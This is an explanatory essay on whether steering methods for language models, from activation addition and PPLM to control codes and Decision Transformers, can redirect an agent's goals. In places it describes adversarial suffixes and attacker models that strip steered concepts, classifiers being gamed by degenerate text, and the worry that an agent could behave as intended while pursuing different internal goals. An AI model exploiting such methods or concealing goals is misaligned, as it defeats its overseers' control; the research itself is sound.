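# Whether methods that steer topic and sentiment can also steer a model's goals

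## What steering is, and what would count as steering a goal

Steering a language model means changing its behaviour in a chosen direction while it runs. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, and several steering methods can reliably set the topic of the continuation or how positive it sounds. Some guide the model with a second network that classifies text, some use labels included in the model's training data, and some add numbers to the model's internal state. In 2023 the researchers who introduced activation addition, a method of the last kind, conjectured that it could also change a network's goals. If they are right, a developer could redirect an agent (a model that acts through tools or in an environment) without retraining it. Judging the conjecture requires a rough picture of the inside of a model and a workable definition of a goal.

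### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A page of prose takes hundreds of these runs.

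Between the input and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations. They differ from input to input, while the weights, which training sets, stay the same. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that served in much of the early steering work, this vector has 1,600 entries. The now standard account of the residual stream goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

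$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first added term comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer $L$ the model turns the stream into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad P(\text{next token is } v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

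Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives each vocabulary token $v$ a score $z_v$, and the fraction, known as the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The plus signs matter most for steering. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that the components share. When an experimenter adds a vector at a middle layer, it enters the same channel, and every later layer reads it along with what the network has computed.

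### Where one can intervene

A method can steer a model by changing its weights through further training (fine-tuning), changing its prompt, changing its activations, or intervening in decoding, the step that picks the next token, to raise some probabilities and lower others. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these to ways of altering a path across a landscape: fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and editing activations deflects the path. Some methods do not fit a single category. A control code (a label placed before texts of one kind in training) requires both changed weights and a prompt, and a classifier can act on either decoding or the activations.

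Editing a model's activations does not change its weights, so removing the edit immediately restores the original model. Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility as an advantage. They also rate steering vectors computed from differences between prompts as generally reliable within the domain where researchers developed them, but find mixed evidence on whether the effect generalises to new settings.

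The usual explanation for why adding a vector works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes concepts as directions in its activation space, so moving along a direction turns a concept up or down. Ostermann and colleagues review work that applies the hypothesis to sentiment, truthfulness, political ideology and the language of a text. They don't need it to hold everywhere, only well enough in practice for interventions to have predictable effects. A goal may or may not have such a direction.

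### An attribute and a goal

An attribute is a property that a reader can judge from the text itself, such as topic, sentiment or toxicity. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made GPT-2-XL write about weddings by adding a vector to its residual stream. With the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Scoring this requires only the text and a word list.

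Suppose an agent is arranging a wedding and the venue cancels. The agent looks up other halls, asks the caterer whether the date can move, and asks about a marquee when no hall is free. Its messages might read "Are you free on the 14th?" and "How many chairs fit?", so a count of wedding-related words could find none. If GPT-2-XL with its wedding vector were told that the venue had cancelled, it would probably continue with text about wedding topics such as bridesmaids.

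A goal is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, by different routes when circumstances differ. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a simple version. A goal is a set of states together with a time horizon, and a course of events either satisfies it or fails to. If $W$ is the set of world states in which the couple is married, the agent's goal is $\Diamond([S \in W])$, read "eventually the world is in one of these states". The formula doesn't specify a venue. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Either route satisfies the goal, and which is better depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

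In planning, Richens and colleagues note, a goal and a model of the world together determine a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. An observer sees only the actions, and a change in them can therefore come from the goal or from somewhere else. Suppose the wedding and a company's conference both need the last free hall on the 14th, and that the agent, without steering, books it for the conference. After someone adds a vector, five things might have happened:

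| What changed | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Topic | It books the conference and fills the confirmation with remarks about brides. |
| Belief about the situation | It books the wedding because it treats the conference as cancelled, and reverses the booking once someone corrects it. |
| Choice of means | It still secures the hall for the conference, by telephone instead of email. |
| Persona | It takes on the character of a devoted wedding planner and favours the wedding until a user asks it to drop the role. |
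| Goal | It knows that both events are going ahead, books the wedding, and keeps working for the wedding when that booking falls through. |

The persona row is the least clear-cut. A character has aims as well as a manner of speaking, so a vector that changes the persona may also change the goal for as long as the persona lasts. Whether that counts as steering a goal depends on how consistently the new aims hold across settings, which an experiment can test.

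### Five tests

We can ask five questions about any claim that an intervention changed a system's goal. Does the system now choose differently between outcomes? Does the shift last over many steps? Does the system find a new route when the usual one is blocked? Is it still competent? Does the effect carry over to new situations?

The test of choice needs two outcomes that exclude each other, such as bookings for two events in one hall. Only one booking can go through, so the test measures which event the model books, not how much it talks about weddings. But a changed choice doesn't necessarily show a changed goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk through grid mazes to a goal square. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked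 it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This doesn't show that the agent had the goal of owning keys. The key attracted it, most of all where collecting it added no steps, and a steering vector could create a similar attraction. It is therefore worth checking whether the model still makes the new choice when that choice has a drawback, such as a longer path.

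Persistence matters because a single altered decision may reflect only a momentary influence. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested persistence with block-stacking tasks. In one task, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time, and equally often added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply. In another, a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. They caution that language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action, so a simple count of steps can overstate their persistence. An experimenter who adds the steering vector at every step also makes its influence last automatically, so to count as steering a goal, the steps must also build towards one outcome.

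The test of new routes separates a goal from a habit. An old illustration in psychology contrasts a lover, who climbs the wall between him and his beloved, with iron filings, which press against a card in front of a magnet and never go round it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a laboratory version, in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze after a rat has learned where it is. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, its behaviour depended on the water and on what it knew about the maze, and a fixed habit is a worse explanation. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test with a locked door between the agent and the goal square. In every run, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. So a language model given a goal in its prompt can pass this kind of test, at least in a small maze that it sees in full.

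Without a check on competence the other results are hard to read, because a damaged agent also stops reaching its old outcome. Everitt and colleagues supply a measure. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and compute it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average score, $R_0$ the score of random actions, and $R_c$ the score that the agent could reach with full use of its abilities, which they estimate from its performance on the separate parts of the task. Suppose that random actions score 20, full ability 60, and the unsteered agent 50. Its goal-directedness is 0.75. Steering then lowers its score to 30. If the subtasks show that it could still reach 60, the measure drops to 0.25, and the agent has largely stopped pursuing the old outcome. If its abilities now support only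 32, the measure is 0.83, and the vector has mainly made the agent worse at its work. The unsteered baseline needs measuring too: most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks.

A steered goal should carry over to new situations. A vector built from emails about halls, for example, should also shift the choice when the agent allocates a budget in a spreadsheet. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their mazes and swapped start and goal, and found no statistically significant difference in the agent's performance. Such details should affect a steered goal about as little. If the effect carried over to other roles and instructions, that would also count against the persona explanation.

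These tests do not measure a goal directly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is unclear how finely to specify a goal. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Likewise, the booking agent's goal might be this couple's wedding, weddings in general, or a hall full of happy people. This is a good objection to any claim to have found a system's goal. It is a weaker objection to a comparison in which the experimenter names two rival outcomes in advance, runs the same agent with and without the vector, and sees which outcome its choices favour. Testing a finer distinction requires another experiment, and there will always be finer distinctions to test. Arghal and colleagues also worry that a system whose internal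 goals differ from the intended ones may still behave as intended when that is useful to it, so they study activations alongside behaviour.

### The conjecture of 2023

Activation addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and adds the difference to the residual stream. The researchers who introduced the method in May 2023 suspected that such additions "can adjust the goals being pursued by a network at inference time", that is, while it runs. Their main evidence about goals came from a different system, a small network trained to find cheese in mazes, which they had redirected with similar edits.

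The researchers reasoned that an agent's weights hold its general dispositions, while its activations carry information about its current situation. If training leaves an agent with several goals that different situations switch on, then the activations also carry information about which goal is on, and editing them could switch on a different one. On this reasoning, an edit can only select among goals that the weights already encode. The researchers thought three conditions would be enough for an addition to trigger a motive such as being helpful: the weights contain the machinery for it, some direction in the activations engages that machinery without much harm to other abilities, and some pair of inputs differs mainly along that direction. They thought the main problem was finding such a pair. They also acknowledged that the technique might change only minor points of style.

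In their later paper, Turner and colleagues use softer wording and "speculate" that activation addition "changes the model's currently active mixture of goals and priorities". A mixture could mean a blend of behaviours or a blend of goals, and an edit that produces the first need not produce the second. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that in one case wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and in another wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging its two routes might send it straight to the large cheese, past both small ones, whereas a rat with the combined goal would collect all three. Turner and colleagues' experiments could not distinguish these possibilities, since they measured topic, sentiment, toxicity and factual recall, and the paper notes that the effect on reasoning had not been examined.

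## Guiding generation with an attribute classifier

Several years before activation addition, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) edited activations to steer the text of a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. Their method, described in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), uses an attribute model, a classifier that estimates how far a text has some attribute, such as being about science. PPLM doesn't change the language model's weights, so steering toward a different attribute only requires a different classifier. The same method might steer a goal if someone could build a classifier for "this agent will bring about outcome X".

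### Bayes' rule for text

A language model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. To write positive text one needs $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of $x$ among texts that have the attribute $a$. One can train a model to produce that directly, or obtain it from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The classifier supplies the second factor. The sign $\propto$ means that one multiplies the factors for every candidate and then divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and only three tokens can follow (the numbers are invented):

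| Next token | Language model | Classifier: text is positive | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| hot | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| delicious | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.500 |

"Delicious" goes from the least likely token to the most likely. "Cold" remains possible, because a text that calls the soup cold may still turn out positive. A token with zero probability under the language model would stay at zero whatever the classifier's score, so the rule can only reweight tokens the model might have written anyway.

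### One step of PPLM

PPLM does not carry out this multiplication token by token. It changes the model's activations so that the model itself becomes more likely to produce text with the attribute. The activations in question are the keys and values, two vectors that each attention layer computes for every position. (These "values" have nothing to do with the value functions discussed below.) The model stores them in a cache, $H_t$, and earlier text influences later tokens only through this cache. For each new token, PPLM goes through the following steps:

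1. **Forward pass.** From the latest token $x_t$ and the cache $H_t$, the model computes the distribution $p_{t+1}$ over next tokens. The attribute model computes $\log p(a \mid x)$.
2. **Gradient.** A backward pass finds how $\log p(a \mid x)$ would respond to a small change in each number in the cache.
3. **Update.** A correction $\Delta H_t$, which starts at zero, moves in the direction that raises the attribute's probability:

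$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}, \qquad \text{where } g \text{ is the gradient from step 2, taken at } H_t + \Delta H_t$$

4. **Staying close to the original.** The same update also reduces $\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_{t+1} \,\|\, p_{t+1})$, where $\tilde p_{t+1}$ is the distribution with the changed cache and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it has moved from the original one.
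5. **Sampling.** The model runs again with the cache $H_t + \Delta H_t$. PPLM blends the new distribution with the old one and draws the next token from the ten most likely:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\, \tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\, p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how strongly the attribute model affects each update, $\gamma$ controls how much the size of the gradient matters, and $\beta$ makes the blended probabilities sum to one. Dathathri and colleagues repeated the update three times per token for topics and ten times for sentiment. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and $\gamma_{gm}$ between 0.8 and 0.95, a range that gives the steered distribution most of the weight in the blend.

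They tried two kinds of attribute model. The simpler is a bag of words, a list of words on a topic, and requires no training. Its score is the total probability that the next token is on the list:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i} p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

The science list includes "research", "laboratory" and "experiment". Raising the probability of listed words also produced related words not on the list. One science sample used "question" and "philosophers" before its first listed word, "laws".

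The sentiment classifier has one layer and about a thousand parameters per attribute. It averages the language model's final-layer outputs over the text so far and estimates whether the text is positive or negative. It was trained on movie reviews, but it also worked on openings such as "The potato". During generation, it guides the model based only on how the next token would change the score.

### What PPLM achieved and what it cost

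Nine annotators judged whether samples had the intended topic or sentiment, and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Dathathri and colleagues compared single samples with samples that they had ranked by the attribute model's score, both with and without the change to the cache:

| | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Intended sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, single sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
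| GPT-2, ranked | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered, single sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, ranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Most of the improvement on topics came from the gradient, but on sentiment, choosing among ordinary GPT-2 samples worked about as well as steering and produced text that read better. The effect of steering also varied widely between topics. Without ranking, it raised the share of samples on religion from 5.2% to 56.9% but had no effect on space or computers. A separate sentiment classifier, trained on other movie reviews, showed the same pattern but with smaller gaps (52.2% for a single GPT-2 sample and 78.8% for steered, ranked text).

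Later comparisons were less favourable to PPLM. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested it on neutral prompts, which GPT-2 Large continued positively half the time. PPLM raised the share of positive continuations to only 52.7%, while perplexity rose from 29 to 142. PPLM also barely changed the model's toxicity.

PPLM is slow because every token requires several forward and backward passes. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM on GPT-2-XL, compared with 0.06 without steering. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) found that PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token in a dialogue system. They therefore used PPLM to produce example replies and trained small add-on modules on them. Generating with these modules took 0.12 seconds per token.

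### Reweighting tokens directly

The methods that followed left the activations alone and applied Bayes' rule to the next-token probabilities, as in the soup example. The difficulty is the number of candidates: an ordinary classifier would have to run once for each of tens of thousands of tokens. GeDi gets round this with a second, smaller language model trained on control codes. The small model predicts the next token twice, once under the code for the desired attribute $c$ and once under the code for its opposite, and Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a class probability for every candidate at once. GeDi then samples from

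$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

An exponent $\omega$ above one strengthens the steering. With $\omega = 2$, the probability of "delicious" in the soup example would rise from 0.50 to 0.71. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token on GPT-2-XL, about a thirtieth of PPLM's time.

DExperts uses two small models, an expert trained on text with the attribute and an anti-expert trained on text with the opposite one. It adds the difference between their token scores to those of the main model:

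$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

On the neutral prompts where PPLM produced 52.7% positive continuations, DExperts produced about 94%. On prompts that had led GPT-2 to negative continuations every time, only 36% of DExperts' continuations were positive.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, came closest to what steering a goal would need, because their classifier predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. They trained it on every prefix of each example, labelled with the attribute of the whole text. In one test, the model was given the first line of a couplet and had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of 154 Shakespearean first lines, and PPLM on none. Looking ahead was not FUDGE's only advantage, since Yang and Klein found that PPLM's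 predictors of metre and rhyme were poor. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have fitted after the seventh syllable, but FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth, a small case of choosing a means to an end.

### From an attribute to an outcome

To steer a goal in this way, the attribute $a$ has to become "this course of action will succeed". The classifier then estimates the chance of success from the present situation, which reinforcement learning calls a value function. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define it for a prompt $X$ and a partial response $Y_{1:t}$ as

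$$V(X, Y_{1:t}) = P_{\pi}\big(r(X,Y) = 1 \mid X, Y_{1:t}\big)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the completed response succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\pi$ is the policy that writes the rest. Consider again the agent whose wedding venue has cancelled, with three possible next messages and invented numbers:

| Next message | Model | About weddings | Wedding takes place | Steered by topic | Steered by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
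| "Are you free on the 14th?" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| "Congratulations to the happy couple!" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| "The wedding is off." | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The topic classifier labels all three messages correctly, but it steers the agent away from the only useful one. A more accurate topic classifier would not help, because the messages do not show whether a wedding followed. Someone has to record that for messages like these.

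A classifier trained on finished text is also less suited to scoring unfinished text, because it judges the text so far rather than what is likely to follow. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises an earlier decoder, ARGS, for applying scores meant for whole responses to partial ones, which gives noisy guidance. It also criticises training on partial texts labelled by the single ending that followed, as in FUDGE, because a partial text's value is an average over all the endings that might have followed. With enough similar examples the single endings average out, so this is mainly a problem when data is scarce. It gets worse as tasks get longer and each attempt takes more compute. If chance affects the outcome, these labels also fail to separate good decisions from lucky ones.

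The value also depends on $\pi$. For example, asking one hall after another is a good plan only if the agent won't stop after two refusals. An estimate learned from one agent's attempts may therefore be wrong for another agent, or for the same agent after steering changes how it acts.

### Value-guided decoding

Several decoders, beginning with Controlled Decoding in 2023, multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Einbinder and colleagues point out that this also amplifies errors in the estimate of $V$. If no estimate is off by more than $\eta$, at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability can end up on the wrong tokens. For $\eta = 0.1$, this limit is 5% at $\lambda = 1$ and 46% at $\lambda = 10$.

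Their alternative is a filter that rejects any token whose estimated value is below a threshold and keeps the remaining tokens' probabilities in their original proportions. Errors in the estimate then matter only for tokens near the threshold. A probe, a small network that predicts from the model's hidden states whether the finished response will be safe, provides the estimate. On one set of prompts, the unsteered model's responses were harmless 76% of the time. Controlled Decoding raised this to 79.5% and the filter to 93.5%. On two other sets, the filter led by three to four points. This is good evidence that a value function can guide a language model from partway through a response, but the outcome it predicts, harmlessness, is still a property of the text.

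Other work in 2026 used predictions of task outcomes as the guide. *KARL* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and applies Value-Guided Search, a 2025 method. A small language model, called the value model, learns from past attempts to predict whether a partial attempt will end in a correct answer. The agent generates several continuations, the value model scores them, and the search continues from the best one. The paper reports that a value model with only 4 billion parameters is enough to guide the agent to better results. *V-VLAPS* (2026) applies the idea to a robot. Each training episode is labelled 1 if the robot completed its task in time and 0 otherwise, and a value function learns to predict that label from the internal states of the robot's policy. A tree search in simulation then favours actions that lead to high-value states.

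Systems of this kind could in principle pass the tests that a topic classifier fails. If every hall refuses, an accurate value function lowers the score of asking halls and raises the score of hiring a marquee, so the agent changes its plan. The goal then belongs to the combined system. The language model proposes actions, and replacing the value function redirects the system to another outcome. But each new goal needs its own record of successes and failures, and the system can select a workable action only if the language model proposes it. Tree search also requires a way to try actions without consequences, which is possible for a robot in a simulator but not for an agent sending real emails.

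### Satisfying the classifier without having the attribute

These methods all search for text that scores well, which can include text the classifier scores highly by mistake. Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to steer continuations of "The potato" towards science at increasing strengths. At a step size of 0.04, the model still wrote sentences about researchers and molecular structure, but at 0.05 it repeated the word "experiment" over and over. That repetition scores almost perfectly under the bag-of-words formula because nearly every token is on the word list, but it is not writing about science. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens kept later text coherent.

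A second automatic measure, such as perplexity, can miss the failure. Yang and Klein tested a decoder that adds a fixed bonus to the score of every word on a list, and it often just repeated the list. Its perplexity was 33.8, better than the unsteered model's 37.1, because repetitive text is easy to predict. But human readers rated its fluency 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the unsteered model.

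The gap is harder to see with learned classifiers. In the dialogue experiments of Madotto and colleagues, PPLM's replies satisfied the classifier that steered them 73.3% of the time, but satisfied separate classifiers only 49.5% of the time. Part of this difference must come from the training data, since classifiers trained on different texts also give different results on ordinary replies. Human judges found the intended attribute more often in PPLM's replies than in unsteered ones, so the steering had a real effect, but the steering classifier's score probably overstated it. A similar doubt applies to the harmlessness results of Einbinder and colleagues, because the same language model labelled the probe's training data and judged the final responses.

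This happens because the procedure selects for high scores. A classifier that wrongly approves one text in a thousand does well on ordinary text, but a search for high scores will find those errors far more often than chance would. Stronger steering and more candidates both make this worse. When the classifier predicts outcomes, the errors can also go unnoticed, because a plan that only appears likely to succeed may read well, unlike an obvious failure such as "experiment experiment experiment".

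A value estimate inside the model is open to the same error. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of the language model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether its current approach is likely to work. They derived it from games in which a player has to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, by comparing activations before and after a paragraph met the rule. On mathematics problems, activations along this direction dropped just before the model wrote "Wait" and changed course. When they increased activations along this direction, the model said more often that its answer would be correct and corrected itself less often. On programming problems, it wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments. These changes are signs of greater confidence, but they don't show that the model gave more correct answers.

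This counts against the obvious way to steer goals with PPLM, which would be to follow the gradient of a success probe. The probe's estimate is computed from the same activations that the gradient changes, so an update can raise the estimate without changing the plan, or even suppress doubts that would have improved it. Reweighting tokens is safer because the estimate then comes from text that the model has processed without interference. Jiang and colleagues also tried raising the value of one option in a user-supplied list, but the model did not choose that option more often.

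## Training a model to follow control codes

Classifiers steer a finished language model from outside. A developer can instead train the model on texts that each begin with a control code, which is a label describing the text. A user then writes the code for the desired kind of text, and the model continues from it without any search or reweighting. A code's effect depends on what the labels in the training data describe. Most describe where a text came from or how good it is, but some describe what an action led to, and those come closest to steering a goal.

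### Codes for kinds of text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. They took the codes from the source of each text, so nobody had to label anything by hand. There are about 50 main codes, including Wikipedia, Books, Reviews and some 40 names for Reddit forums, such as Horror, Legal and Diet. Each training sequence of 256 or 512 tokens began with its code $c$, and the model learned to predict every token from the code and the tokens before it:

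$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

This is the distribution that PPLM and GeDi approximate through Bayes' rule, learned directly.

The codes mainly control style and topic. After the prompt "A knife", the Horror code produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the Reviews code produced a review from a satisfied customer. Adding a rating between 1.0 and 5.0 to the Reviews code sets the sentiment. A few codes select a task, such as translation or answering questions.

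Some codes that never occurred in training also work. For part of the data, the code included the web address of the page, and users can invent new addresses. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister and varied the date. With 2007 the model wrote about Bush and Blair, with 2014 about Obama and Cameron, and with 2018 about Trump and May. (Gordon Brown had already replaced Blair by the date in the 2007 address.) The parts of these invented addresses had appeared in codes during training. If a word never served as a code or as part of one, the model has not been trained to treat it as anything but ordinary text.

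Codes can also combine in new ways. When Keskar and colleagues put the translation format after the Diet code, the model wrote a coherent passage about losing weight in alternating English and German sentences. The Translation code alone did not produce coherent passages, because its training data consisted of shuffled single lines. The diet forum had longer posts, so the Diet code added coherence as well as its topic. A code stands for everything its texts have in common, including things the user did not ask for.

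That example and a French prompt under the Politics code show that new combinations can work, but two examples can't show how often they do. Fifty codes have about $10^{15}$ possible combinations, and training can cover very few of them. *MOSAIC* (2026) learns a few vectors for each category of safety rule and places them before the input of an otherwise unchanged model. The paper lists interference between combined categories among its main difficulties.

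### Codes for quality

A code can also record a judgement. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to score every sentence of the training data for toxicity. Each sentence then received a "good" or "bad" code, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. A model with 124 million parameters was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of both kinds of text. When it generated text starting from the "good" code, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

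Learning from the low-scoring documents seems useful. The model trained with codes roughly matched an ordinary one on tests of language understanding, though it did worse on programming problems. Training without those documents also reduced unwanted content, but on two of the three tasks it lowered capability more than any other method Korbak and colleagues tried.

In an experiment on leaks of personal information, models also scored lower for leaks when the codes were introduced earlier in training. The leak score was 0.0013 with codes throughout training, 0.0018 with codes in the second half only, and 0.0023 with codes in about the last tenth. Prompts designed to cause leaks had to be refined for ten rounds to raise the first model's score to the level that a model given codes late in training reached after one round. The first model's score showed no sign of levelling off after those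 ten rounds.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why a code might resist such pressure. Let $k$ be the kind of text, say encyclopedia or forum, and $w$ the text so far. Without a code, the model has to infer $k$ from $w$:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid w) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid w)\; P(\text{next token} \mid k, w)$$

Whoever writes the earlier text therefore influences the first factor, and a few forum-like sentences can shift an article into forum style. If the control code specifies $k$, the first factor drops out.

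Castillo and colleagues' model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 codes. Each stands for a concept they found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations down into many features. The codes mark which concepts are present or absent in the next stretch of about 256 tokens. They enter through a separate encoder, whose output the main network can use but the text cannot change. Between stretches, the model predicts the next codes, and a user steers it by shifting that prediction towards a target. To represent a concept outside the 844, Castillo and colleagues compute a mixture of codes from example texts or a one-sentence description.

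They tested this by adding suffixes to the user's instruction that were meant to remove the steered concept from the reply. After they searched for effective suffixes, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score. Two stronger models that received the concept in their prompts, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, kept 26% and 19%. Pythia-2.8B is a fairer comparison because its size and training are similar to Mancelle-3B's. Fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt, it kept 85%. The difference was larger when they trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which broke 2 of 37 steered concepts in Mancelle-3B and 21 of 47 in Pythia. But adding vectors to the residual stream weakened the codes about as much as it weakened other steering methods, so the protection covers attacks through the input but not changes to the network's activations.

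Mancelle-3B answered 35.0% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 38.6% for a fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to repeating their training data nearly ten times. They repeated it because labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

### Codes for outcomes

In all these models the code describes the text that follows it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used a code that describes a result. They trained a transformer on records of an agent's attempts at a task, each a sequence of states $s$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$. Before every state they inserted the return-to-go, the total reward that the agent went on to collect:

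$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The model learns to predict each action from what precedes it. To use the model, one sets the first code to the desired return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the desired return is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next code is 7.

A code for the outcome is the nearest thing to a control code for a goal. An email asking a hall about free dates would carry the code for success if the wedding later took place, whatever its wording. The same code can also lead to different actions in different states. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks has three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty, and the third has a door that gives a reward only if the agent took the key. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while a model trained to imitate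 all the attempts succeeded 1.6% of the time. The code had made picking up the key much more likely, although doing so gave no immediate reward.

Imitating only the successful attempts worked equally well (95.1%), but it produces a model with a single behaviour, whereas a Decision Transformer can also do badly on request. In the video game Pong and two simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues obtained returns close to the ones they had asked for over a wide range. The transformer seems to matter less than the control code. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small network without a transformer does about as well on most standard tasks.

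A return specifies only how much reward the agent should collect. To make the agent choose between a wedding and a conference, the code has to specify the outcome. *RvS* (2021) treats conditioning on a goal as a separate type of conditioning, and *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to robots that reach for, push or pick up objects. Such codes could make an agent pass the test of choosing between two outcomes. Persistence is less informative here because the code stays in the input at every step.

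### Asking for a lucky result

The standard failure of these codes appears in a task with one decision. A safe action always pays 5. A gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it earns 1 on average. Suppose the training data holds 1,000 attempts, half of them gambles:

| Return requested | Matching attempts | What the model does | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 winning gambles | Always gambles | 1 |
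| 5 | 500 safe actions | Always plays safe | 5 |
| 0 | 450 losing gambles | Always gambles | 1 |

A request for 10 leads to the same behaviour as a request for 0. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. If $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data and $g$ is the requested return, a perfectly trained model follows

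$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

For $g = 10$ the probability of gambling is $(0.5 \times 0.1)/(0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 1$. The request works like telling the model that the attempt will end with 10, and only gambling can lead to that result. So the apparent new goal is closer to a false belief about the future.

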